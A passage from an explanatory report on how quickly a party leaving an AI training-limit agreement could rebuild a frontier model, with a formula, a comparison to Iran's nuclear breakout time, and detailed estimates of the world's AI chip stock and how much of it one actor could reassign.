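# How quickly frontier AI could be rebuilt from the world's existing chips: estimating reconstitution time

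## What reconstitution time is and how it is calculated

Reconstitution time is how long a country or company would need to rebuild a frontier AI model (one of the most capable in existence) after leaving an agreement that limits the training of such models. It assumes that the chips are already in place. Under several proposed agreements, companies would keep their data centres and continue selling AI services, so a party that left could switch the same machines back to training. The time needed depends on how many chips it can switch, how fast they work together, how much computation the model takes, and how long the other steps take.

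Today's AI models are very large sets of numbers called weights. Training is the computation that finds good values for the weights, first using text and then using practice tasks with rewards, a stage called reinforcement learning. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. Both consist of vast amounts of arithmetic. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the total FLOP of a training run is the usual measure of its size.

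A training limit caps the size of training runs, or a proxy for it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written for the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. People could keep using existing AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would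 require companies to spend all their computing power on inference for outside customers, which leaves none for training runs of any size.

None of these limits reduces the number of chips. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research all use the same chips, so computing power can be moved between them. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose using this to slow AI down. In their example, a company cuts the share of its computing power that goes to improving capabilities from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. Reconstitution would move computing power back to improving capabilities. Some manufacturers sell chips specialised for inference, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that owners could probably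 convert some of these to training without much effort. Inference chips would therefore be reassuring only if they were deliberately designed to be bad at training.

Scher and colleagues expect the parties to such an agreement to distrust each other. An inspector can establish that one party is complying today, but how much that reassures the others depends on how long that party would need to rebuild frontier AI if it stopped complying. If rebuilding takes two years, the others have time to notice, argue and restart their own programmes, but if it takes six weeks, the model may be finished before they agree on a response.

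### The formula

The estimate has two parts, one for the main computation and one for everything around it:

**T = setup time + the larger of C / (N × s × P × u) and the serial limit**

The values in the last column below are round numbers for illustration.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C, training requirement | total FLOP needed to produce the model | 10^27 |
| N, operational stock | chips installed, powered and working, in H100-equivalents | 1,000,000 |
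| s, reassignable share | fraction of N that one actor could move to a single training effort | 25% |
| P, peak speed | most operations one H100 can perform in a second | 2 × 10^15 |
| u, utilization | fraction of peak speed that a real training run achieves | 40% |
| Setup time | all the time outside the main computation: moving customers, preparing clusters, testing and finishing the model | 30 days |
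| Serial limit | shortest time the run can take with any number of chips | 40 days |

The world's chips come from several makers and generations, so N needs a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), which estimates the computing power that large developers use, converts other chips into equivalents of the H100 (H100e), a widely used Nvidia AI chip. It divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, or compares 16-bit speeds if the chip cannot do 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. With N in this unit, P is fixed at the speed of a single H100. Because the conversion covers only peak arithmetic speed, u has to account for differences in memory or in the links between chips.

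In the example, the party moves 250,000 H100e, which would perform 5 × 10^20 operations a second at full speed and perform 2 × 10^20 at 40% utilization. Dividing 10^27 by the latter rate gives 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. This is longer than the serial limit, so the amount of computing power is the limiting factor, and T is 30 + 58 = 88 days.

If the party moves half of the stock, the division gives 29 days. The run still takes 40 days, because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, and in this example the chain of steps cannot finish sooner. T is therefore 70 days. Doubling the chips saves 18 days instead of 29, and moving the entire stock would save nothing more.

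As long as the division gives the larger number, only the ratio of C to the product of the other four terms matters. Halving C has the same effect as doubling s. A twofold error in utilization changes the estimate as much as a twofold error in the number of chips in the world, though people tend to argue more about the number of chips. Setup time adds a fixed number of days, which having more chips doesn't necessarily reduce. The formula also assumes that computation starts only after setup ends, so a party that began training on its first chips while still moving the rest would finish somewhat sooner than the formula gives.

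### Breakout, catch-up and construction

Three other lengths of time come up in the same debates, and writers do not always keep them apart.

Breakout time is the closest concept to reconstitution time. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, define it for dangerous AI development as "the time it takes to succeed once efforts start in earnest". Success here means reaching a dangerous threshold, which may be beyond anything that anyone has built. In that case, nobody knows how much computation (C) is needed, or whether more computation would be enough without new ideas. Reconstitution means regaining a capability that somebody has already trained a model to reach. If an agreement pushes the parties back below a model they used to have, reconstitution time (T) is the first part of their breakout time. If it freezes them where they are, with their best models still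 running, they have nothing to rebuild and spend their whole breakout time advancing beyond those models.

A lagging rival's catch-up time depends on knowledge as well as chips. Gan defines it as the number of months a leader could halt and still remain ahead. In Gan's illustrative numbers, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader, because 81% of its progress initially comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that source disappears as the gap closes. A party that has trained the model before does not depend on ideas from a leader.

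Construction time applies to a party that lacks chips, or the buildings and power to run them. Barnett and Scher list the time to make chips and the time to build a data centre as research questions separate from the time to reach a given capability. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses construction time to decide how much notice a country should give before withdrawing. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build facilities for them. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months to build, and the fastest frontier facility so far took around four, so Finke recommends four months' notice. This approach is reasonable for a newcomer, but it doesn't apply to a signatory whose data centres are already full and running, which would need only T.

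### The Iranian precedent

Negotiators have built an agreement around a length of time before. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, aimed to keep Iran, for more than a decade, at least 12 months away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* gives the limits that produced this figure. Iran could install 6,104 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and use 5,060 of them for enrichment for ten years. It could hold no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. Before the negotiations, Iran was two to three months away, according to the Arms Control Association (2021). In January 2019, US intelligence agencies still judged that the deal had stretched "a few months" to about a year.

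The calculation has the same structure as the formula for T. The material for one bomb (25 kilograms of uranium-235, by the International Atomic Energy Agency's convention) corresponds to C, the centrifuges to the reassigned chips, and the output of each centrifuge to P × u. To account for utilization, analysts used the observed performance of Iran's centrifuges, which was several times below their theoretical capacity. Uranium that Iran had already enriched gave it a head start, much as a partly trained model would.

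Breakout time and reconstitution time (T) both estimate how long an open rush would take. The Arms Control Association notes that US intelligence thought Iran was more likely to use secret facilities, a "sneak-out". A breakout estimate for declared sites does not cover that case, and T likewise does not cover a secret effort to rebuild frontier AI.

Iran's breakout time also changed with the terms of the deal. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that even with full compliance it would fall to about ten weeks in year 13 and under three weeks by year 16, as limits expired. But the United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. In December 2020, the Arms Control Association estimated the breakout time at three to four months. In November 2024, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation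 estimated it at a week or less. Breakout time and T both depend on the limits and stocks in place at a particular date.

The comparison is weaker because AI chips have a very large civilian use. The deal could lengthen Iran's breakout time by taking centrifuges out of service, but an agreement that protects ordinary AI services has to leave most of N in service and lengthen reconstitution time by other means.

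Chips are not used up, either. They are free to train another model as soon as a run ends, whereas the uranium in one bomb is not available for a second. In this respect, centrifuges are a better comparison than enriched uranium, which people often choose because it is also a scarce physical input that states can try to track. An estimate of T also leaves out less of the time needed than the 12-month estimate for Iran did. The Arms Control Association considers it very unlikely that Iran would break out to get a single weapon, and adds that turning the material into a working device would take several months or longer, so the 12 months understated the time to a usable arsenal. T already includes the finishing work, and one model is enough because its owner can copy the weights at almost no cost.

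Finally, a developer with good models and the chips to run them can use those models to work on the training code and data for the next model, which may lower C or raise u while the attempt is under way. By contrast, a country that has half the uranium it needs cannot use it to enrich the other half faster.

AI is easier to control than centrifuges in one respect, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, whereas most centrifuge components have several suppliers around the world. This helps to restrict future chips but does little about those already in data centres.

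### A pause defined by breakout time

In September 2026, ahead of a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, one proposal applied the Iranian design directly to AI. Its author argued that an agreement should set the permitted level of capability so that a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to get from there to gravely dangerous AI. "Dangerous" meant AI that could improve itself with full autonomy or enable biological attacks on people. The author opposed freezing AI at the current frontier, and also opposed a simple cap on chips or on the size of training runs.

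The main reason is that current models already speed up work on their successors, so the author expects the step from 80% to 100% of the way to danger to take less time than the step from 60% to 80%. A level that is harmless in itself may therefore be too close to danger for anyone to catch a violator in time. The figure of two to three years includes a further safety margin. The author wants to be confident that the true time is at least one year, because institutions react slowly and many hold their top-level meetings annually. The author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months.

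The author believes that full self-improvement is only one to two years away at current rates, so keeping a margin of two to three years would mean returning to weaker models. The proposal suggests destroying the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos/Fable 5.1. Models whose weights anyone can download limit how far back a pause can go, because no authority can recall them, and the author places them six to eight months behind the leaders. A pause could also allow stronger models if it allowed fewer chips. One that permits a stronger model but N chips might have about the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model and 2N chips. The limit on models should also change with circumstances. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority in charge could order the deletion of the best permitted model and fall back to the previous one.

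The argument for a margin is sound if progress does accelerate in this way. But the numbers rest on the author's own sense of how far off the danger is, and the author grants that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The delay from deleting weights can be calculated. Deleting GPT-6 sets its owner back by T, the time it would take to train GPT-6 again. If T were ten weeks, deletion would provide ten weeks of the two or three years, and the rest would have to come from fewer chips or a lower starting point.

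### What counts as rebuilt

Using the formula requires specifying what the party starts with and what it must end up with. Two cases show why.

If a party kept the weights of its old model and "rebuilt" means having that model again, T is close to zero. This would be common, because the draft by Scher and colleagues allows the continued use of existing AI. If "rebuilt" means training an equivalent from scratch, T may be months, but the number is of little interest because a party that still has the model would not bother to retrain it. The other parties presumably fear a stronger model, and the time to build one is breakout time. In an intermediate case, a party might have deleted the finished model but kept the version from before reinforcement learning, so that it had to repeat only that second stage. It would already have rebuilt the model by a test based on pretraining loss, which, as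 Kaplan notes, does not depend on that stage, but it might still need much more work to pass a test of what the model can do.

The other case is a party that must match a rival's model it never had. Finke, for instance, assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A Chinese developer that wanted to match the American frontier could count its own chips, but the C in its formula would be the FLOP it needs with its own methods and data. That could be several times the American figure, and nobody can measure it before the developer has succeeded. The developer might also need months of research before it could start the main run. The estimate would then be of catch-up time, which depends only partly on the number of chips.

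The formula works best for a party that trained the model itself and still has the methods, data and people, but no longer has the weights. That party's own engineers, at least, know C, and T measures what the chips can do. Having kept weights lowers C, in the extreme case to zero. Missing knowledge raises C and adds research time that the formula does not include.

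## How many AI chips are in operation worldwide

By the middle of 2026, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 31 million Nvidia H100s (31 million H100-equivalents, or H100e). Perhaps 20 to 25 million H100e of this was running and so counts towards the operational stock (N). Both figures are estimates. Most chip companies do not publish how many chips they sell, so the research group Epoch AI infers sales mainly from their revenue.

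### From revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates chip sales by Nvidia, the largest seller, from the company's quarterly accounts, which separate data-centre revenue into computing and networking (cables and switches). Epoch AI takes the computing revenue, subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, and splits the rest between chip models using what Nvidia's executives tell investors. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price to get the number sold.

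Nvidia's computing revenue was $38.9 billion in fiscal year 2024 (February 2023 to January 2024). About 80% of it, or $31 billion, came from the H100. At an average price of about $30,700, that is roughly 1 million H100s.

The price is the least certain number in this calculation. Reported H100 prices range from $20,000 to $40,000, because large customers get discounts and some reports include the server around the chip. Epoch AI's model can be checked against shipment figures disclosed by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and the similar H200) and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, not counting China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, the model's total is about 7% below Nvidia's.

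The last step, converting chips to H100e, can greatly change the estimate. In 2024 Nvidia sold almost a million H20s, a chip it had weakened to comply with US export rules for China. By peak arithmetic speed, each H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, so together they add about 140,000 H100e to the total.

The other companies disclose less, and Epoch AI uses a different method for each:

- **Google** designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them from the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on them in 2025. To find the price, it adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then adds Broadcom's profit margin. A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make and sells for about $12,000. One research firm put the price at $8,000, and at that price the same money would have bought 50% more of them.
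- **Amazon** disclosed in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips. A month earlier, Epoch AI had estimated 2.5 million from evidence about Amazon's data centres. A Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's peak speed, so the correction removed about 0.7 million H100e.
- **AMD** reports its AI chips and its ordinary server processors as one figure. The company did say that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates the other periods from that figure and from comments by executives. It then divides by prices as it does for Nvidia.
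- **Huawei** has no revenue model at all. Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates and arrives at about 800,000 chips in 2025, or 530,000 H100e. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000 chips, possibly because it counted only those made entirely in China. Using the lower figure would reduce the world total by about 2%.

Epoch AI has since added Cambricon, a smaller Chinese company whose 2025 sales total about 30,000 H100e. Epoch AI's count leaves out gaming chips, Intel's AI chips, the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras. It estimates that the missing AI chips probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

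Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database gives 90% confidence intervals for individual chips and quarters, which mostly extend about 1.5-fold either side of the central estimate. The world total should be somewhat more certain, because an overestimate for one company can offset an underestimate for another, and because the data are best for Nvidia, which accounts for over 60% of the total.

### The total and its growth

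Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) gave the first total, estimating that more than 15 million H100e of computing power had been sold by then. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) gave about 20 million H100e for the end of 2025. Most of the increase comes from the later cut-off date, as the same article puts sales up to the end of September 2025 at about 16 million.

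The AI chips sold by mid-2026 had a combined computing power of about 31 million H100e. This estimate starts from the mid-2025 total of about 12 million H100e and applies the 2.6-fold growth over the following year that Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

The total can also be estimated from the growth in quarterly sales. According to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, sales would have risen from about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 to 5 million and then 6.3 million in the next two quarters, which again brings the total to 31 million. The two estimates are not independent, because both growth rates come from the same sales database.

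Chip sales and the stock of chips are growing at similar rates now, but the rates can differ. If sales grow by the same factor every year, the stock eventually grows by that factor too. After a surge in sales, the stock grows faster for a while because the existing stock is small compared with new sales. Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, and the stock still tripled in 2025 before its growth slowed to 2.6-fold.

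The stock of chips would keep growing even if sales levelled off. If companies kept selling 6.3 million H100e a quarter after mid-2026, the stock would rise from 31 million to about 56 million H100e in a year, or 1.8-fold. How this growth changes reconstitution time (T) depends on whether an agreement restricts new chips as well as training.

The 4.6-fold growth in Li's title refers to the capacity to run AI agents. That capacity also depends on memory and the links between chips, so the figure does not apply to N.

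Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth has slowed recently, but it is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may also reflect a temporary gap between chip generations, because by July 2026 Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next chip, Rubin. However, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e.

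### Chips sold and chips working

A delivered chip cannot run until it is installed in a data centre with power and network connections. Epoch AI's sales figures count chips that are ready to install, even if they are not yet running. To estimate how many are in operation, Epoch AI assumes that the number equals the total sold some months earlier. This gives about 16 million H100e at the end of 2025 if the delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two.

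The shorter delay is based on reports from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. In May 2025 it reported about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it, and by late 2025 it said this took weeks. The longer delay is used because Nvidia may record a sale when a server manufacturer takes the chips, before a cloud company receives the finished servers.

The table applies both delays to later dates. The 2025 sales figures come from Epoch AI, and the 2026 figures assume that quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

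| End of | Sold to date (million H100e) | Working, one-quarter delay | Working, two-quarter delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 16 | 12 | – |
| December 2025 | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| March 2026 | 25 | 20 | 16 |
| June 2026 | 31 | 25 | 20 |
| September 2026 | 39 | 31 | 25 |
| December 2026 | 49 | 39 | 31 |

On these assumptions, N is between 31 and 39 million H100e at the end of 2026. The estimate is sensitive to the assumed delay between sale and operation because most of the chips are new. Even a six-month delay would mean that 40% of the computing power ever sold was not yet working at the end of 2025.

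### Whether chips are piling up in warehouses

In *Where're All The AI Chips?*, Zitron (2026) argues that the delay is far longer. He writes a newsletter critical of the AI industry, and attributes almost all of Nvidia's revenue growth to cloud companies buying chips speculatively and taking years to install them.

The main evidence concerns Microsoft. A source gave Zitron, who was working with The Guardian, data showing that Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI chips, with a capacity of about 2 gigawatts. Bloomberg later reported that the company had about 12 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, only about 2 of which centred on AI chips. Microsoft had claimed to be adding a gigawatt a quarter. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that the company had chips "sitting in inventory" that it couldn't plug in.

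Microsoft has therefore probably owned chips it had no power for. The number is unclear because Zitron has a count of chips in operation but no matching count of chips bought. Zitron was also unsure at first whether the data included chips set aside for OpenAI, though Bloomberg's similar figure makes a large omission less likely. Data centres also run ordinary servers, so the other 10 gigawatts are not evidence of stored AI chips.

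It is easier to test whether such delays are normal across the industry. If the average delay between sale and use were a year, the chips working at the end of 2025 would be those sold by the end of 2024, about 7 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together were using about 3.5 million H100e at the end of 2025. Those estimates rest largely on the power capacity of the data centres these companies use, so unused chips elsewhere would not inflate them much. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab add about 2.6 million, although these estimates are less certain and depend more on what the parent companies own. That would leave less than 1 million for Google's cloud customers, the systems that choose posts and adverts on Meta's platforms, and every other user in the world, which is not plausible.

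Evidence on Amazon's Trainium2 chips supports the same conclusion. Amazon launched them in late 2024, and Epoch AI estimates from satellite data and company statements that about 1 million of the roughly 1.4 million delivered were running at two sites by the end of 2025. Few of them can have sat unused for as long as a year after delivery.

Zitron could still be right that a very large number of chips are idle. A two-quarter delay would leave about 11 million H100e uninstalled in mid-2026, even if no chip had waited for years. Delays may also have grown during 2026 if data centres and power supplies have not kept up with sales. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of the year, which could reflect strong demand, many chips being stuck in storage, or both. Higher prices do give owners a strong reason to install the chips they have.

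If the average delay had reached a year by mid-2026, N would have been 12 million instead of 20 to 25 million. The owners of the remaining chips could still install them later, even if an agreement stopped all new sales.

### Failed and retired chips

Epoch AI's totals include chips that have since failed or been retired. In a February 2025 estimate of the computing power of Nvidia's chips alone, Epoch AI put losses from hardware failure at about 7%, and at most 27%. A 7% loss would reduce the figure of 16 million H100e working at the end of 2025 to 14.9 million, and a 27% loss would reduce it to 11.7 million. The 27% loss would lower the figure about as much as another quarter's delay.

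A loss near 27% is unlikely for the current stock because so few of the chips are old. AI chips probably last three to six years. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about 1.6 million H100e for 2022 and 2023 combined, or 8% of everything sold by the end of 2025. Even if all of those chips had failed, a 27% loss would require about a fifth of the chips less than two years old to have failed too. A deduction of 7% is reasonable and small compared with the uncertainty about installation.

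### A report that implies 44 million

Figures in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), an article in the technology newspaper DigiTimes, imply a much higher total of about 44 million H100e. Liang reports that more than 60 very large data centres had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100e in July 2026, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power (12 million ÷ 0.27 ≈ 44 million).

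This does not fit the sales data. Companies had sold about 31 million H100e by the end of June, and another month of growth at the same rate would bring the total to about 34 million. Even after adding 10% for chips that Epoch AI doesn't track, the total is well short of 44 million, and that is before subtracting chips waiting to be installed.

Unfinished sites most likely explain the discrepancy. Liang's count of data centres, which comes from Epoch AI, includes both operating sites and sites under construction. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), which uses the same Epoch AI data, showed 76 operating and 20 under construction in November. The 12 million may therefore include unbuilt capacity, while the 27% may refer only to capacity already running. If so, about 8.4 million (27% of 31 million) would be running and the other 3.6 million would be under construction. This explanation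 is a guess, but even if it is wrong, 44 million is too high to use for N.

### An estimate from chip production

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, is a largely independent check. It estimated the world's stock at 10 million H100e in March 2025. Dean modelled how many chips the industry could produce, given the limited supply of high-speed memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. For 2023, Dean started from an estimate that Nvidia had shipped 1.2 million H100e and assumed this was about 60% of the market, which gives a total of 2 million.

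Epoch AI's totals were about 7 million at the end of 2024 and 12 million in mid-2025, so its figure for March 2025 would be about 9 million. The gap that month is about 10%, but it was much wider earlier.

| End of | Dean (million H100e) | Epoch AI (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 8.5 | about 7 |
| 2025 | 18 (forecast) | about 20 |

Most of the 2.4 million difference at the end of 2023 comes from older chips. Dean's figures imply that about 2 million H100e existed at the start of 2023, whereas Epoch AI's data start in 2022 and include only 0.3 million for that year. The rest comes mainly from companies other than Nvidia. Dean's and Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's 2023 sales are close, at 1.2 million and 1.1 million. But Dean's assumption about market share implies another 0.8 million from other companies, mostly Google, while Epoch AI has about 0.2 million for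 Google and no figures for AMD, Amazon or Huawei before 2024.

Differences in definition explain little of the gap between Dean's total and Epoch AI's. Dean excludes chips less than about a quarter as efficient as the H100, which should make Dean's total smaller. Dean also accounts for the number of bits in each operation when comparing chips, but Epoch AI notes that this usually makes little difference.

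The two estimates agree for 2024, at about 5 million H100e of new chips. By the end of 2025, Epoch AI's total had passed Dean's forecast. The disagreement about older chips now has little effect on N. Even if Dean was right about all 2.4 million, adding them would raise the mid-2026 sales total by only 8%, and many of those chips are near the end of their working lives.

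## How much of the stock one actor could reassign

Between 31 and 39 million H100e may be working at the end of 2026, but no company or government controls them all, so any one actor could use only part of this stock to rebuild a model. The reassignable share (s) is the fraction that actor could use.

Several parties often have some control over the same chip. Amazon owns about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at a campus in Indiana, Anthropic uses them, and the site is under US law. Those chips count towards Amazon's share of the world total by ownership, Anthropic's by use and the United States' by location, so adding the three kinds of share together would count the same chips more than once.

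The starting point for s depends on the kind of actor. For an AI company, it is the chips the company uses, rented or owned, because its staff decide what runs on them. For a cloud provider, it is the chips the provider owns, minus those it has rented out and cannot take back. For a state, it is the chips on its territory, which it can direct only as far as its laws and tolerance for disruption allow. A state may also be able to direct some chips abroad through its companies.

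### Ownership

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It gives no confidence interval for the combined figure, but its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives intervals for two of the five companies. Google owned about 5.0 million H100e (90% interval 4.3 to 5.9 million), or 25% of the roughly 20 million sold by then, and Meta owned about 2.3 million (1.9 to 2.8 million), or 12%. That would leave about 7 million for the other three companies.

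These figures include chips not yet installed. Epoch AI estimates that Google has 3.4 million H100e in use (2.6 to 4.6 million), or about 21% of the 16 million in use worldwide (assuming a three-month delay between sale and use). Google probably owns more AI computing power than any other company, so the largest owner has only about a fifth to a quarter of the total.

### Use

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers with the most computing power, all of them American.

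| Developer | Computing power used, end of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own figure for power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a rough estimate of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a rough estimate of the lab's share |
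| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | SpaceX's statements about its data centres |

OpenAI's figure is one of the firmer estimates. The company said it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this to a number of chips using the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives almost the same result, 1.64 million H100e.

The figure for Anthropic is weaker because it relies on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain part of the gap. The Indiana campus alone had about 470,000 H100e, so a total far below a million is unlikely.

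In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working computing power at the end of 2025, and that all five developers had less than half. The newer estimates in the table are consistent with this: OpenAI and Anthropic have 2.9 million H100e, or 18% of 16 million, and the five developers have 6.1 million, or 38%. With a two-quarter delay, the share held by OpenAI and Anthropic rises to 24%, but the share held by all five rises only to about 47%, because a longer delay also lowers the estimates for Google and Meta.

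The two companies' share has probably grown since. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that each will reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would give each about four times the computing power it had a year earlier. OpenAI would then have about 7 million H100e and Anthropic 4.8 million, together about a third of the working stock.

Anthropic's spending suggests a lower number. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At $2 per H100e-hour (typical 2025 contract prices plus the 30% rise in early 2026), that would rent about 2.3 million H100e for the quarter. Doubling this by December would be hard, so the pair's share of the working stock is probably closer to a quarter than a third.

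### Location

About 72% of the computing power acquired since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's data on chip imports (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The US share is rising, and was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Epoch AI can trace the chips through customs records because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan.

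Other estimates of the US share are close to this. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters were on US soil in May 2025. The US share of working chips may be slightly below its share of acquired chips, because a larger fraction of US chips are new and some of those will still be waiting for installation.

China's share is less certain. It has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. This gap has been attributed to export controls and to China's reliance on weaker chip models.

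Smuggling adds some uncertainty, but probably not much. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers this $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling. At about $30,000 per H100e, that would buy roughly 100,000 H100e, or 0.5% of the world total at the end of 2025. Smuggling through other routes could raise this figure.

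### What the chips are doing now

The next table divides the 16 million H100e working at the end of 2025 by use. It combines Epoch AI's estimates with some assumptions.

| Use | Million H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training at the five developers | 3.6 | 22% |
| Serving the five developers' models to customers | 2.5 | 16% |
| Recommendations, advertising and other internal systems at Google and Meta | 1.6 | 10% |
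| Everything else | 8.3 | 52% |

OpenAI spent about half of its computing budget on research and development in 2025, which corresponds to about 0.9 million H100e. Anthropic spent more than half of its budget on the same, and the table uses an assumed share of 60%.

Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's AI computing power went to its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that about a third of that half served DeepMind's Gemini models to businesses, and that DeepMind had a little over half of the remainder for research and consumer products. That share comes to about 1 million H100e. The table's figure for research alone is 0.9 million, which may be too high, but Alphabet's spending on shared AI research also suggests a figure of around 1 million.

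The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training takes 40% of Google's computing power. If the cloud business has half, only 10% would be left for consumer Gemini, search, advertising, maps and everything else, so 40% is probably too high.

Meta's recommendation systems, which choose the posts and adverts that users see, are themselves large AI models. In mid-2025, analysts thought these systems used 50 to 60% of the company's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab has 52% of the chips, with an interval of 33 to 81%, and describes the estimate as rough. For both Meta's lab and SpaceXAI, the table uses an assumed 70% as the share of computing power that goes to research.

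The last row is the largest and the least documented. It includes smaller language-model developers, companies running open-weight models, image and video generation, biology, robotics and nearly all Chinese use. Microsoft's own service running OpenAI's models could account for up to about 0.4 million H100e of it.

Anthropic has published more about how it divides its computing power than its competitors have. Its September 2026 publication, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, lists three measures that it wants the public to be able to follow, one of which is the allocation of computing power. Anthropic called computing power one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). In the week of July 13 to 20, safety work used about 6% of research computing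 and work driven by AI agents used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Both figures are shares of research computing, so they don't help to estimate how much of Anthropic's total computing power goes to research.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to its IPO filing. Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). This split is not far from the starting point of Larsen and Dean's invented example.

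"Research" and "inference" overlap. Larsen and Dean point out that companies run their own models to test them, write code and generate the practice attempts used in reinforcement learning. All of this is inference, but it serves research, and a company could stop it without losing customers.

Under a training limit, companies would switch many of their research chips to serving customers. Today's split between the two uses is a rough guide to how many chips a company leaving the agreement could switch back, since Anthropic already runs a very large business with less than a third of its computing power serving customers. The guide becomes less reliable the longer the agreement lasts, because customers would come to depend on the extra capacity.

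### Contracts

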